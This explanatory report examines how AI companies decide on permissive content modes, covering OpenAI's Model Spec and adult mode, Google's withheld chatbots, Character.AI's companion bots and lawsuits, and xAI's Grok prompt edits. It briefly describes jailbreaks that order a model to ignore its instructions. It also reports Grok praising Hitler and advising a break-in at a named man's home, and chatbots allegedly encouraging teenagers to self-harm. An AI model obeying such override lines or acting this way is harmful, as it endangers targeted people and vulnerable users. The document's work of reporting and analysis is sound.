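# Why AI companies ship permissive content modes, and what happens to internal safety objections

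## What a permissive content mode is and who decides to ship one

A permissive content mode is a product setting, feature or policy change that deliberately lets an AI system generate material it previously refused, or that rival systems refuse. Examples include sexual chat, sexualised images, offensive political text, and pictures or videos of real people. Much of this material is legal for adults in most countries and is mainly a risk to the company's reputation, but some of it, such as sexual images of real people made without their consent, is a crime in many places.

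The cases below come from five companies: Google, which had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT existed but kept it from the public; Character.AI, the start-up that two of that chatbot's inventors later founded; xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of Grok; Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram; and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Disputes over permissive modes are partly about the content and partly about who has the power to decide on a release. Safety staff, the employees whose job is to foresee or limit harm, may be able to stop a release or only to warn against it.

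The word "deliberately" matters in the definition because a model can also produce an explicit story after a jailbreak or by accident, and the user cannot tell the cause from the story. In a jailbreak, the user defeats limits that the company still wants, for instance by writing the request in code or pasting in a line that orders the model to ignore its earlier instructions. In an accident, the company changes something and unintentionally moves a limit. OpenAI apparently had a small accident of this sort in June 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company released a new version of its o4-mini model to improve the length of answers, then withdrew it in less than a week because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags.

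Accidental and deliberate permissiveness can be hard to tell apart. A company may discover that its model is permissive by accident and leave it that way, and after a few months the permissiveness is no longer accidental. It may also loosen a rule on purpose and get far more permissive behavior than it intended. Published rules help a little, but only if the company keeps them current. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), one purpose of the spec is to help people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature."

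### One request, six layers

A guardrail is any measure that limits what a system generates. Companies put guardrails in written policy, refusal training, the system prompt, classifiers, age gates and product settings. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) includes a worked example in which a user asks ChatGPT for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, so anyone can look up what written policy required at that date.

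In that document OpenAI gives every rule a level of authority. No instruction to the model can override Root rules, and only OpenAI can change System rules. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can change Developer rules, users can change User rules, and even implicit context can override Guidelines. The ban on sexual content involving minors is a Root rule, while the rule against erotica is a System rule. Under the erotica rule, the approved answer to the train request is a story that keeps the sexual tension but leaves out the explicit detail. Neither the user nor the maker of a romance-writing app can lift this limit, but OpenAI can lift it for a single product or age group without changing the rest of the document. In a note under the rule, OpenAI wrote that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" and that it was exploring how to allow erotica in age-appropriate contexts.

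Loosening written policy changes what counts as a correct answer. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, OpenAI relaxed the Spec's rules on sexual and violent content as a move away from "AI paternalism" and permitted written erotica in appropriate contexts. OpenAI also announced that one section of the new edition would cover every reason it intended its models to have for refusing a request. Once that list is complete, a refusal for any other reason is a fault to fix. The train story is still open to argument. The October 2025 text makes an exception for artistic contexts, and a short story is art by most accounts, yet OpenAI's own example treats the explicit version as a violation.

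The company has revised the document several times since. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced an edition that groups the guidance under five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the earlier text and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same.

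This text has no effect on the train story until the company trains a model on it. Refusal training is the stage at which a model learns which requests to decline. In its simplest form, it teaches the model to either comply or decline, and the user who asks for the train story is refused. With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI moved to a method that *From hard refusals to safe-completions* calls output-centric, which trains the model to give the most helpful answer that stays within the safety limits. A model trained this way should write the train story and fade to black. Loosening the training changes where the fade comes. It also tends to be slow, since it usually requires a new version of the model, and imprecise. According to OpenAI, training lags behind the written rules, can teach behaviour that contradicts them, and never covers every situation, and a model can behave well in training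 for reasons that fail elsewhere.

The system prompt, the standing instructions the company gives a model before the user's first message, is much quicker to change because it needs no new training run. Under OpenAI's ranking, permission for the explicit train story could go here, in a sentence or two telling the model that the user is an adult and has asked for explicit fiction. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by editing the system prompt, according to its release notes. A company that reviews new models carefully may have no comparable review for a few lines of text, which can reach every user the same day. But a prompt can only bring out behavior that the model is still able to produce after training, and no system message can override OpenAI's Root rules.

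Even if the policy permits the explicit story and the model writes it, the product may block it because a classifier, a separate model that labels requests or outputs, has labeled the text as sexual. Companies typically have to choose which categories to block and how certain the classifier must be before the block takes effect. For the train story, loosening would mean dropping the block on sexual content between adults while keeping the one on content involving minors. This is hard to do when a story never gives the characters' ages. A strict threshold blocks a lot of harmless fiction about adults, while a lax one lets through some sexual text about teenagers. If a company loosens only the classifier, most users notice no difference, because the model still declines to write the scene. The change benefits users with a working jailbreak, because the classifier no longer blocks what they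 get the model to write.

An age gate makes access depend on the user as well. OpenAI relies partly on age prediction, which estimates whether a user is under 18 from account signals and behaviour, without an identity document. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists some of the signals, including how long the account has existed, what hours the user is active, patterns of use over time, and the age the user gave. If the estimate is under 18, ChatGPT reduces several kinds of content, including sexual and romantic role play. It also defaults to the restricted version when the estimate is uncertain. An adult wrongly given that version can restore full access with a selfie, which an outside identity service checks. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) adds separate principles for users aged 13 to 17.

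Before a company permits erotica, an error at the age gate does little harm. A fifteen-year-old whom the system mistakes for an adult asks for the train story and gets the version that fades to black, much as an adult would. After the change, the same error gives a child the explicit version. The gate therefore has to be more accurate once it controls access to explicit material, and one that was good enough one month may be inadequate the next even though nobody has altered it. Loosening the gate itself would mean treating doubtful cases as adults, which would spare many adults the selfie but let more teenagers through.

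Product settings determine how people come across explicit fiction. A company can make it a setting that is off by default, or leave it on for every adult. It can allow text but withhold voice and images, which OpenAI's rule on erotica also covers. If the system has stored a preference from an earlier conversation, it could respond to a vague request for a love story with an explicit one. Such small choices can change the number of people affected more than a rewritten policy does, and the staff who make them may see them as routine design work.

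The explicit story reaches the user only if it passes every one of these layers, so one team can tighten the restrictions, but loosening them may take several. In a complaint on OpenAI's community forum titled "The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No.", a user objected that ChatGPT still refused requests for explicit writing after the company's chief executive had announced erotica for adults. This is one user's anecdote, and it relies on ChatGPT's answers about its own future rules, which are poor evidence of what OpenAI had decided. Still, such a mismatch is what one would expect from a company that has changed its announced policy but not yet its model. Where a company has few layers, or weak ones, a single edit may be enough to loosen the restrictions.

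### Advice, gates and vetoes

Job titles differ between companies, but launch decisions tend to involve similar roles. Product managers propose the feature and are responsible for how many people use it. Product policy staff write the rules on what users may request and what the system may produce. Trust and safety teams enforce those rules after release, so they handle the reports and often see the abuse first. Model behaviour staff turn the rules into training material and tests. Lawyers estimate the liability. The chief executive can usually settle a disagreement among the others, or pre-empt it by announcing the feature. The American Bazaar reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced ChatGPT's planned adult mode in October 2025, and that Fidji Simo, who ran the company's consumer products, spoke to reporters about it. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president of product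 policy, opposed it, according to TechSpot's summary of a report in *The Wall Street Journal*.

An opponent's influence over a release depends on whether the company has given her advice, a launch gate or a veto. Advice is the right to be heard. A policy lead might write a memo arguing that the age gate will misjudge too many teenagers, and the product chief can disagree and ship. A launch gate is a review that a product must pass before release. If the review only requires somebody to test the age gate, the product passes however bad the result is. If the company set a maximum error rate in advance, a result above it blocks the release unless someone with authority waives the limit. A veto is formal power to stop a release. A head of trust and safety who can withhold her signature has a veto only if no colleague can sign in her place and no superior can overrule her. Otherwise she can still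 cause delay, which may matter a lot when a competitor's launch or a regulator's deadline is near.

Influence over the decision depends on more than formal powers. If a lawyer writes that a feature probably breaks the law, the warning is hard to ignore even if she has no veto, partly because the memo might surface in court. A safety chief with a formal veto may never use it if doing so would end her career at the company.

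OpenAI says anyone at the company can propose an edit to the Model Spec, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final version. Dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from research, product, safety, policy, legal and communications weigh in. The company says it was pleasantly surprised to find that real consensus is often possible once people write the trade-offs down precisely. This is good evidence of wide consultation on the document, but the staff who approve its wording could have any of the three powers over a launch. The policy lead who helped draft a cautious rule on erotica may have no say in when the company switches on the exception.

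AI companies' most formal reviews focus on catastrophic harm. They follow frontier safety frameworks, which are published rules for testing and restricting models that might, for example, help someone build a weapon. OpenAI says its version, the Preparedness Framework, focuses on risks from frontier capabilities, while the Model Spec covers how models should behave across a wide range of situations. Writing a sex scene takes no frontier capability, so a request like the train story falls under the Model Spec. A company could therefore comply fully with its frontier framework while releasing an adult mode that its own policy staff opposed.

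### What the evidence can prove

Most of these decisions happen in meetings and messages that outsiders never see, so the public record is incomplete. Company statements are the easiest part to check, and they are good evidence of what a company wanted people to believe on a given date. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that when critics attacked the erotica plan in October 2025, Altman replied in a post that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world." The post shows that he defended the plan in public and on what grounds, but not whether revenue or user numbers weighed more heavily in private. Published rules have a similar limit. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article on the October 2026 Model Spec, points out that the spec describes desired behaviour and quotes OpenAI's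 admission that its working models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

Leaked internal rules are stronger evidence of intent because nobody wrote them to impress the public, and they are stronger still once the company confirms they are genuine. They can show that staff considered a kind of output and marked it acceptable, but not how often the system produced it. A leaked page may also be a draft, or may be missing another page that qualified it.

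A complaint in a lawsuit contains one side's allegations, which its lawyers chose for their effect and a judge may never test. Emails and sworn testimony that emerge during the case are stronger evidence, although each side still quotes the passages that suit it. Anonymous employees can describe meetings that left no documents, but readers can't judge their motives or how close they were to the decision. Their credibility therefore depends largely on whether several of them independently tell a reporter the same thing and whether any documents support them.

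Departures are probably the weakest evidence of how companies treat internal objections, although they are the most tempting to use. OpenAI fired Beiermeister in January 2026, after she had criticised the adult mode. A male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination, and according to the account TechSpot relayed, this was the reason for the firing, which had no connection with issues she had raised. The American Bazaar reported that Beiermeister told the *Journal* the allegation was "absolutely false." The events fit at least three explanations: the company punished her for objecting, the dismissal had nothing to do with her objection, or the quarrel over adult mode damaged relations so much that a complaint managers would otherwise have settled quietly led to her dismissal. To choose between these, it would help to know when the colleague complained, how OpenAI had treated other executives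 who faced similar accusations, and what happened to other people who opposed the mode. Resignations are also hard to interpret, though less so, because people who leave over a principle often have a better offer or an old grievance as well.

The public record also underrepresents objections that succeed. When safety staff stop a launch, the public usually never hears of it, because the company has no reason to advertise a product it decided was too dangerous and the objectors have no reason to leak. Suppose safety staff at a company object to twenty features in a year and stop fifteen. Of the five that ship, two cause scandals that bring the objections into the newspapers. A reader sees two objections, both overruled, although the staff won three times out of four. Readers can also overestimate the staff's influence, because employees who expect to lose may not object, and a company where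 this is habitual will have very few overruled warnings to leak.

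## Google withholds a chatbot and its inventors found Character.AI

In January 2020 Google announced Meena, a chatbot that could talk about almost anything, but did not let the public try it. Google also held back Meena's successor, LaMDA. Daniel De Freitas, the engineer who had started Meena, and Noam Shazeer, who joined him to build LaMDA, left Google in late 2021 and founded Character.AI. Families later sued Character.AI over the deaths of teenagers. This sequence is the obvious evidence for the displacement argument, the view that blocking a launch at one company only moves the product to another with fewer checks.

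### What Google refused

Meena was very good by the standards of 2020. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), Google's researchers had crowd workers chat with several bots and mark whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The average of the two marks was 79% for the full version of Meena, 86% for humans and 56% for the best of the other bots. The score had no component for safety, but the team did remove training messages that a commercial classifier rated as unsafe or offensive, and used another classifier to screen Meena's replies during the tests.

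Google did not think this was enough. Its announcement, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020), cited the difficulty of "tackling safety and bias in the models" as the reason for not releasing a demo. Nichol quoted the passage in VentureBeat.

The best account of the internal argument is Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report. Meena's team had asked for a limited release, like OpenAI's release of its early text generator GPT-2 to researchers. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, told the *Journal* that Google's leadership refused because Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Nemade spoke on the record but can only vouch for the early refusals, and the *Journal* relied mostly on unnamed people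 for the later ones. A Google spokesman said the chatbot had been through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases for various reasons over the years.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had announced the seven principles around 2018, when employees were protesting against a military drone contract. The principles were meant to limit unfairly biased technology and required AI tools to be "built and tested for safety," but they did not specify what counted as passing. Nobody has described a test that Meena failed or a score it would have needed, so the principles seem to have let executives decide case by case how safe a product had to be before launch.

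Those executives also had commercial reasons to set it high. Current and former employees told the *Journal* they feared a public demo might hurt Google's reputation and its search advertising business, which supplied most of its parent company's nearly $283 billion in revenue. Some staff also remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had goaded into supporting Hitler in 2016. There was also evidence for the safety concern. *LaMDA* (2022), the paper on the second chatbot, found that making the model larger improved the quality of its conversation but did less for safety and factual accuracy.

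But in late 2020, Google stopped two of its leading AI ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, from publishing a paper that raised such concerns about the risks of large language models. Both soon left the company. Gebru said Google fired her, which Google denied. The company said the research was not rigorous enough.

De Freitas and Shazeer kept trying to get LaMDA released. They looked for ways to put it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month, and asked for a public demo. The Assistant team ran experiments, but executives would not approve a demo. In May 2021 Pichai showed a conference audience two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper airplane. When De Freitas and Shazeer prepared to leave, Pichai asked them to stay but would not promise a release. In October 2022, almost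 a year after they left, Google (2022) described letting the public try LaMDA in a few demos, with techniques to keep conversations on topic.

### What Character.AI allowed

Shazeer explained his reasons for leaving Google in an interview with the venture firm a16z, an investor in his company, saying there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun" (*Universally Accessible Intelligence*, Shazeer and Wang, 2023). He also wanted to spend a billion dollars or more on training, where researchers had been spending a million, and thought he needed a hugely valuable application to justify it. Google had the money, so this second reason alone need not have made him leave, but Google couldn't justify much spending on an application it wouldn't launch.

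Shazeer also said he chose companions because they could launch sooner. The makers of a medical chatbot would have to be very careful about false information, but "friends you can do really fast," since entertainment is made up anyway. Invented facts had been among the main worries about LaMDA, but at Character.AI, which presented its product as entertainment, they were "a feature." Presenting it that way did not address another risk Google's own reviewers had also written down, that users might become emotionally attached to a chatbot and get hurt.

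Character.AI opened in 2022. Users could write their own characters or talk to other people's, including Socrates, generic psychologists and celebrities. Each character is in effect a system prompt written by a user. Fortune (2023) pointed out that anyone could spend hours talking to an imitation Taylor Swift. The company told the magazine it had received a few requests to remove avatar images and had complied.

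Romantic role-play was common. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes characters that acted as young users' friends, therapists, and sexual and romantic partners. Character.AI banned pornography and filtered explicit replies, so it was more permissive than Google's narrow demos but less permissive than a sex chatbot. But filtering explicit wording does little about a character whose whole premise is harmful. In late 2024 Futurism found popular, easily discovered characters devoted to paedophilia, eating disorders, self-harm and suicide. A year earlier, Shazeer had said on a podcast that the aim was to "get something out there and let users decide what they think it's good for."

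### Bard and the altered risk evaluation

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google's executives briefly held their position, telling employees that releasing models too quickly could damage the brand, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of a *New York Times* report, describes a later meeting between Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, and the research and safety executives on its Advanced Technology Review Council. Walker told them that Pichai was pushing hard to release the company's AI. Jen Gennai, who directed the Responsible Innovation group, later summarised his message for her staff as "This is the company priority" and "Let's get in line." The *Times* reviewed a recording of Gennai, so the quotations are reliable as her words, but they are her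 paraphrase of Walker. Some of the executives said they would maintain safety standards.

The product was Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA. Google asked employees to try it. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report reprinted by Insurance Journal, describes screenshots in which one employee concluded that Bard was "a pathological liar." When another asked how to land a plane, Bard gave advice that would have led to a crash. In February 2023 an employee wrote, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch," and almost 7,000 colleagues saw the message, according to Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*.

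In March two reviewers on Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the release. Two people familiar with the process told the *Times* that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Gennai replied that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should proceed. She said she had corrected mistaken assumptions in the document and "actually added more risks and harms." Google released Bard to some users on March 21 and said these debates were why it released it only as a limited experiment.

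The two versions conflict on whether Gennai softened the document, which only the drafts could settle. They differ much less on the reviewers' power. By Gennai's account, the reviewers were entitled only to list the launch's risks, not to advise against it. Bloomberg adds that a group of senior leaders, including Gennai, approved the limited release. Neither report makes clear whether those leaders knew that two reviewers had wanted to stop it, though this matters a good deal.

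Google can argue that the product had changed since 2020. It told the *Journal* that it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years. But it also said that it often reassesses the conditions for a release, and that with so much excitement about chatbots it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. That is close to saying its standards for release had changed. In 2020 the safety standards and the executives' commercial interest both favored keeping the chatbot internal. Once ChatGPT made waiting commercially risky, the two conflicted and the reviewers lost. So the earlier refusals are weak evidence that Google's safety staff ever had a veto.

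### Lawsuits and bankruptcy

Shazeer and De Freitas returned to Google in August 2024, according to Contrary Research. Google licensed Character.AI's technology as part of the deal, which was worth $2.7 billion according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

That October Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character.AI, Google and both founders, alleging that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide as a result of long, intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. Character.AI and Google settled with her in January 2026, Horwitz (2026) reported for Reuters in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. The companies also settled several similar cases that year. A settlement is not an admission, and no trial decided whether the chatbot had caused her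 son's death or whether Google shared responsibility. Google says it played no role in developing Character.AI's products.

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026 and published the full complaint in October. The complaint quotes chats from 2025 in which characters allegedly encouraged users to starve or cut themselves. Reuters noted that it was unclear how those chats came about, and the filing does not give every user's age. Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters, but has said it prioritises users' safety.

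Character.AI eventually restricted what minors could do. In October 2026, two days after the company filed for bankruptcy, a coalition of 40 attorneys general acknowledged the restrictions but objected that they were voluntary and incomplete, and that a future owner could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) also cites "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement." By the company's own account, then, the lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy, but an expensive product with too little revenue might have failed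 without them.

On December 2, 2026, the company named the winners of its auction in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, an entity backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, bid over $32 million for the platform, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets. The platform's buyer says it will keep the service running and maintain its safety standards. The terms exclude the accounts of users under 18. As of December 5, the court had not yet held its hearing on the sale.

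### Did the refusal move the product?

The displacement argument rests on several claims, some better supported than others. Google's refusal clearly helped drive the two engineers out, since the *Journal*'s unnamed sources and Shazeer himself both say so. Character.AI also seems to have had fewer checks than Google, but the evidence is mostly what appeared on the platform, not information about how the company reviewed its launches.

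It is less clear that Character.AI released the product Google had refused. Google had turned down proposals for outside researcher access, a public demo and a better Assistant. The two engineers took their know-how and built a library of user-written companions open to teenagers, which was more permissive than anything they are known to have proposed at Google. If Google had approved the demo in 2020, they might have stayed, and Character.AI might not exist. Somebody else could still have built companion chatbots. Google's Meena paper had already compared its bot with XiaoIce, a chatbot reportedly optimised for long-term engagement, and OpenAI made ChatGPT without either man. Google's refusal deserves less blame for companion chatbots if they were coming anyway, though it also prevented less.

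People sometimes use displacement to justify a launch, arguing that it is better for a careful company to offer a product than a careless one. This only works if the careful company's version draws users away from the careless one's. The events of 2023 are a rough test of the argument, and they don't support it. ChatGPT was already popular and Google released Bard in March, the same month investors valued Character.AI at more than a billion dollars. By September, according to figures a16z's interviewer put to Shazeer, Character.AI had millions of daily users who spent an average of two hours a day on it. According to Huang, in *Character, a Chatbot Pioneer, Mulls Deals With Rivals Google and Meta*, the start-up had offered "something fun" that its far larger rivals had not. Google would probably have had to offer romantic role-play too to win those users over.

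Blocking a product can also reduce harm even when it reappears elsewhere. Google Assistant had over 500 million monthly users when De Freitas and Shazeer wanted to add LaMDA to it. The attorneys general count about 21 million American accounts at Character.AI and say 2.1 million of them belong to minors. The comparison is crude, because the first figure is worldwide and a companion chatbot may do more damage per user than an assistant that gets facts wrong. Still, a much smaller company with fewer checks does not necessarily cause more harm.

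One case can show that displacement happens, but not how often. This case is famous because the inventors left and their company became notorious, and blocked launches rarely become public when the inventors move on to something else. Estimating the rate would require a list of blocked launches, compiled without regard to what happened next, and a record of where the people and ideas went. The rate may also have risen since Google's $2.7 billion deal in 2024 brought back the two engineers whose launch it had blocked, because anyone in their position now knows that leaving can pay.

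## xAI tells Grok to be politically incorrect

Google held its chatbot back partly to protect its brand, while Elon Musk wanted his to be famous for having fewer limits. He founded xAI in 2023, saying it would be a safer alternative to OpenAI. That November the company released Grok, advertising its "rebellious streak." People can chat with Grok privately, as they can with its rivals, but Grok also has an account on X, Musk's social network, that replies publicly to anyone who types "@grok" in a thread.

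### The case against "woke" AI

Musk says he wants a "maximally truth-seeking AI." He has accused OpenAI of building "woke AI" and promised that Grok would give unfiltered answers, according to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025). His argument, pieced together from scattered posts, is that chatbots absorb their opinions from internet text, which leans left, so a company that wants true answers has to push the other way. When Jordan Peterson complained that Grok sounded woke, Musk blamed training data "overrun with woke nonsense," TechCentral reported. In a July 2025 post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he added that the right "doesn't write very much!"

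The premise has some basis. The pseudonymous commentator Roon, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *No, Grok, No* (2025), thinks a chatbot's assistant personality fits most naturally with encyclopaedias and news articles, and that these are left-liberal. Roon also thinks that simply instructing a model to lean right works badly because the model becomes full of contradictions, and that doing it properly takes thousands of carefully written training examples.

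Unhinged Mode was the crudest expression of this philosophy, and xAI did not claim that its responses were truthful. Musk first teased it in April 2024. By January 2025 xAI's website described it, although users could not yet find the mode. The company promised responses "intended to be objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive," like those of "an amateur stand-up comic who is still learning the craft," according to TechCrunch's *Grok may soon get an ‘Unhinged Mode’* (2025). In February, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI screams louder than the competition*, xAI released a Grok 3 voice feature for paying subscribers that swore, shouted and produced explicit sexual content.

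Grok's sexual features later caused xAI serious trouble, but its rude voice chat is fairly easy to defend. Subscribers who choose Unhinged Mode know roughly what they will get, and they hear the insults in private. Grok's account on X, however, replies in public, sometimes about people who did not choose to interact with it.

### Two edits that xAI disowned

xAI changed Grok's system prompt repeatedly in 2025, and not always on purpose. In February, users found a line telling Grok to ignore all sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added it without asking anyone, and that the company reversed it once users complained. He said Musk was not involved, and he blamed the employee's background at OpenAI, Nolan reported. The edit made Grok less permissive, but by Babuschkin's account, one person could change the instructions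 for every user without anyone else's approval.

In May, Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated subjects, including the roster of the New York Knicks. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's explanation that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), it said the person had bypassed its existing review process for prompt changes. xAI promised a stricter process and started publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

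### The edit Musk wanted

In June, when a user asked about political violence in the United States, Grok answered that the data suggested right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadly. Musk called this "objectively false," accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and said he was working on it, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025). Musk also invited users to contribute statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true."

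On July 4, Elon Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* (2025) quotes lines that the company added to Grok's published prompt on the evening of July 6. xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect," provided they were well substantiated. For questions about current events or statistics, Grok was to look for a range of sources representing all parties.

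These lines apparently did what Musk wanted. *The New York Times* asked Grok political questions under successive versions of its instructions, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises the results. After the July 6 edit, Grok associated the left with more violent incidents since 2016. By July 11, its answers had moved right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy, though it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

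This is a problem for the truth-seeking argument. The evidence on political violence can hardly have reversed in three weeks, so at least one of Grok's two answers depended more on its instructions than on the facts. xAI could reply that the new prompt made Grok consult more sources, and the second answer may have been better. But Musk had announced which answer was wrong before xAI rewrote the prompt, and an engineer who knows the owner's preferred conclusion is badly placed to judge whether the new instructions made the bot more accurate.

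### Sixteen hours in July

The posts praising Hitler followed a separate change, which xAI says was an accident. The company explained it in *Update on where has @grok been & what happened on July 8th* (2025), which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to code upstream of the bot brought back a block of instructions that xAI had stopped using and appended it to Grok's prompt. The underlying language model stayed the same.

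The restored block told Grok, among other things, that it was "maximally based," which is internet slang for holding opinions without caring who disapproves. To find out which lines did the damage, xAI's engineers ran ablations, meaning that they took out parts of the instructions and checked how the replies changed. They blamed three lines:

- Grok should tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct."
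- It should work out the tone, context and language of the post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply "just like a human," keep things engaging and avoid repeating what the post had already said.

Grok takes the earlier posts in a thread into account when it replies, so these lines would do little harm in a thread about football. But if the earlier posts are antisemitic, the first line removes the usual reason for restraint, the second calls for an answer in the same tone, and the third makes a refusal less likely, since refusals are dull. xAI found that Grok reinforced any leanings users had already brought out in the thread, including hate speech. Once Grok had posted one hateful reply, the next user could build on it.

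On July 8 Grok praised Hitler and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler." It also gave a user advice on breaking into the home of Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer and Democrat, and estimated when he would be asleep. Stancil told the *Journal* there were hundreds of posts about assaulting, raping or killing him. He was considering legal action against X.

xAI says it noticed the replies that morning and switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m., about sixteen hours after the update. It deleted the restored instructions and the old code behind them, then reran the threads that had set Grok off to check that the fault was gone. It apologised for the "horrific behavior" and promised more checks before future releases. On the same night, according to GitHub logs cited by Saeedy, xAI also removed the July 6 line about politically incorrect claims, even though its later statement did not list that line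 among the causes.

### How far the explanation goes

xAI is probably right about the trigger. The timing fits, and Mowshowitz noted that by all reports Grok behaved normally in private chat while the public account went wrong. This points to the bot's own instructions or code and away from a newly trained model. But the company published its conclusions without the experiments behind them, and nobody outside could repeat the work.

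Anyone relying on xAI's published prompts to see what might be steering Grok would have missed the line about offending people. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (Willison, 2025), the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the line appears nowhere in the history of prompts xAI had put on GitHub. Other parts of the restored block do match the prompt the company published on May 16, including the instruction not to defer blindly to mainstream authority. So the line was either older than the published versions or in use without being on GitHub.

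xAI's explanation also doesn't account for at least one earlier post. Over the holiday weekend, before both the July 6 edit and the code update, Grok told a user that Jewish executives dominate the big Hollywood studios and that critics link this to progressive ideology in films. The Verge said xAI might have made other changes without publishing them. Mowshowitz, writing on July 9 before the company's statement, suspected extra training. He was confident that the politically incorrect line would have caused nothing like this in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. If he was right about that, the prompt did so much damage because Grok had weaker refusal training.

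Musk's explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. Users did provoke it, and some may have hidden instructions in their posts that the screenshots don't show. Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, told The Washington Post, in *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* (2025), that tricking a bot into saying terrible things is less interesting unless it indicates how the model normally performs. He thought it was hard to say what was normal for Grok. Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references came without prompting.

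Even if xAI's account is entirely correct, only the return of the old instructions was an accident. Someone at the company had earlier chosen to instruct a public bot to offend people and match the mood of the thread. That decision was separate from the July 6 edit but similar in spirit.

The company's testing may also have had a gap. xAI says it tests each new model by itself and again once it is connected to the bot, including by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Its statement doesn't specify whether the July 7 update went through any of this testing. Either the tests missed a fault that users found within hours, or xAI let code that could change the bot's instructions overnight bypass the testing it required for new models.

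### Grok 4 without a system card

xAI released its next model, Grok 4, less than two days after it switched the bot off. Musk did not directly address the malfunction at the launch. The company also published no system card, the report in which a developer sets out a model's capabilities, limits and dangers. A week later xAI had not answered Fortune's questions about whether a card existed or would appear, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI had signed commitments to disclose its models' capabilities and be transparent about risk assessments.

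Dan Hendrycks, a director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and an adviser to xAI, denied that the company had skipped safety testing. He said it had run "dangerous capability evals" but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless." Google and OpenAI had also released models before their system cards were ready, though most leading labs had published some safety information about their strongest models.

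Staff who write a system card must record what the tests found. The card can't block a launch, but it is harder to overrule a warning quietly when the findings are about to become public. Without a card for Grok 4, outsiders could not tell whether anyone at xAI had reservations about the model.

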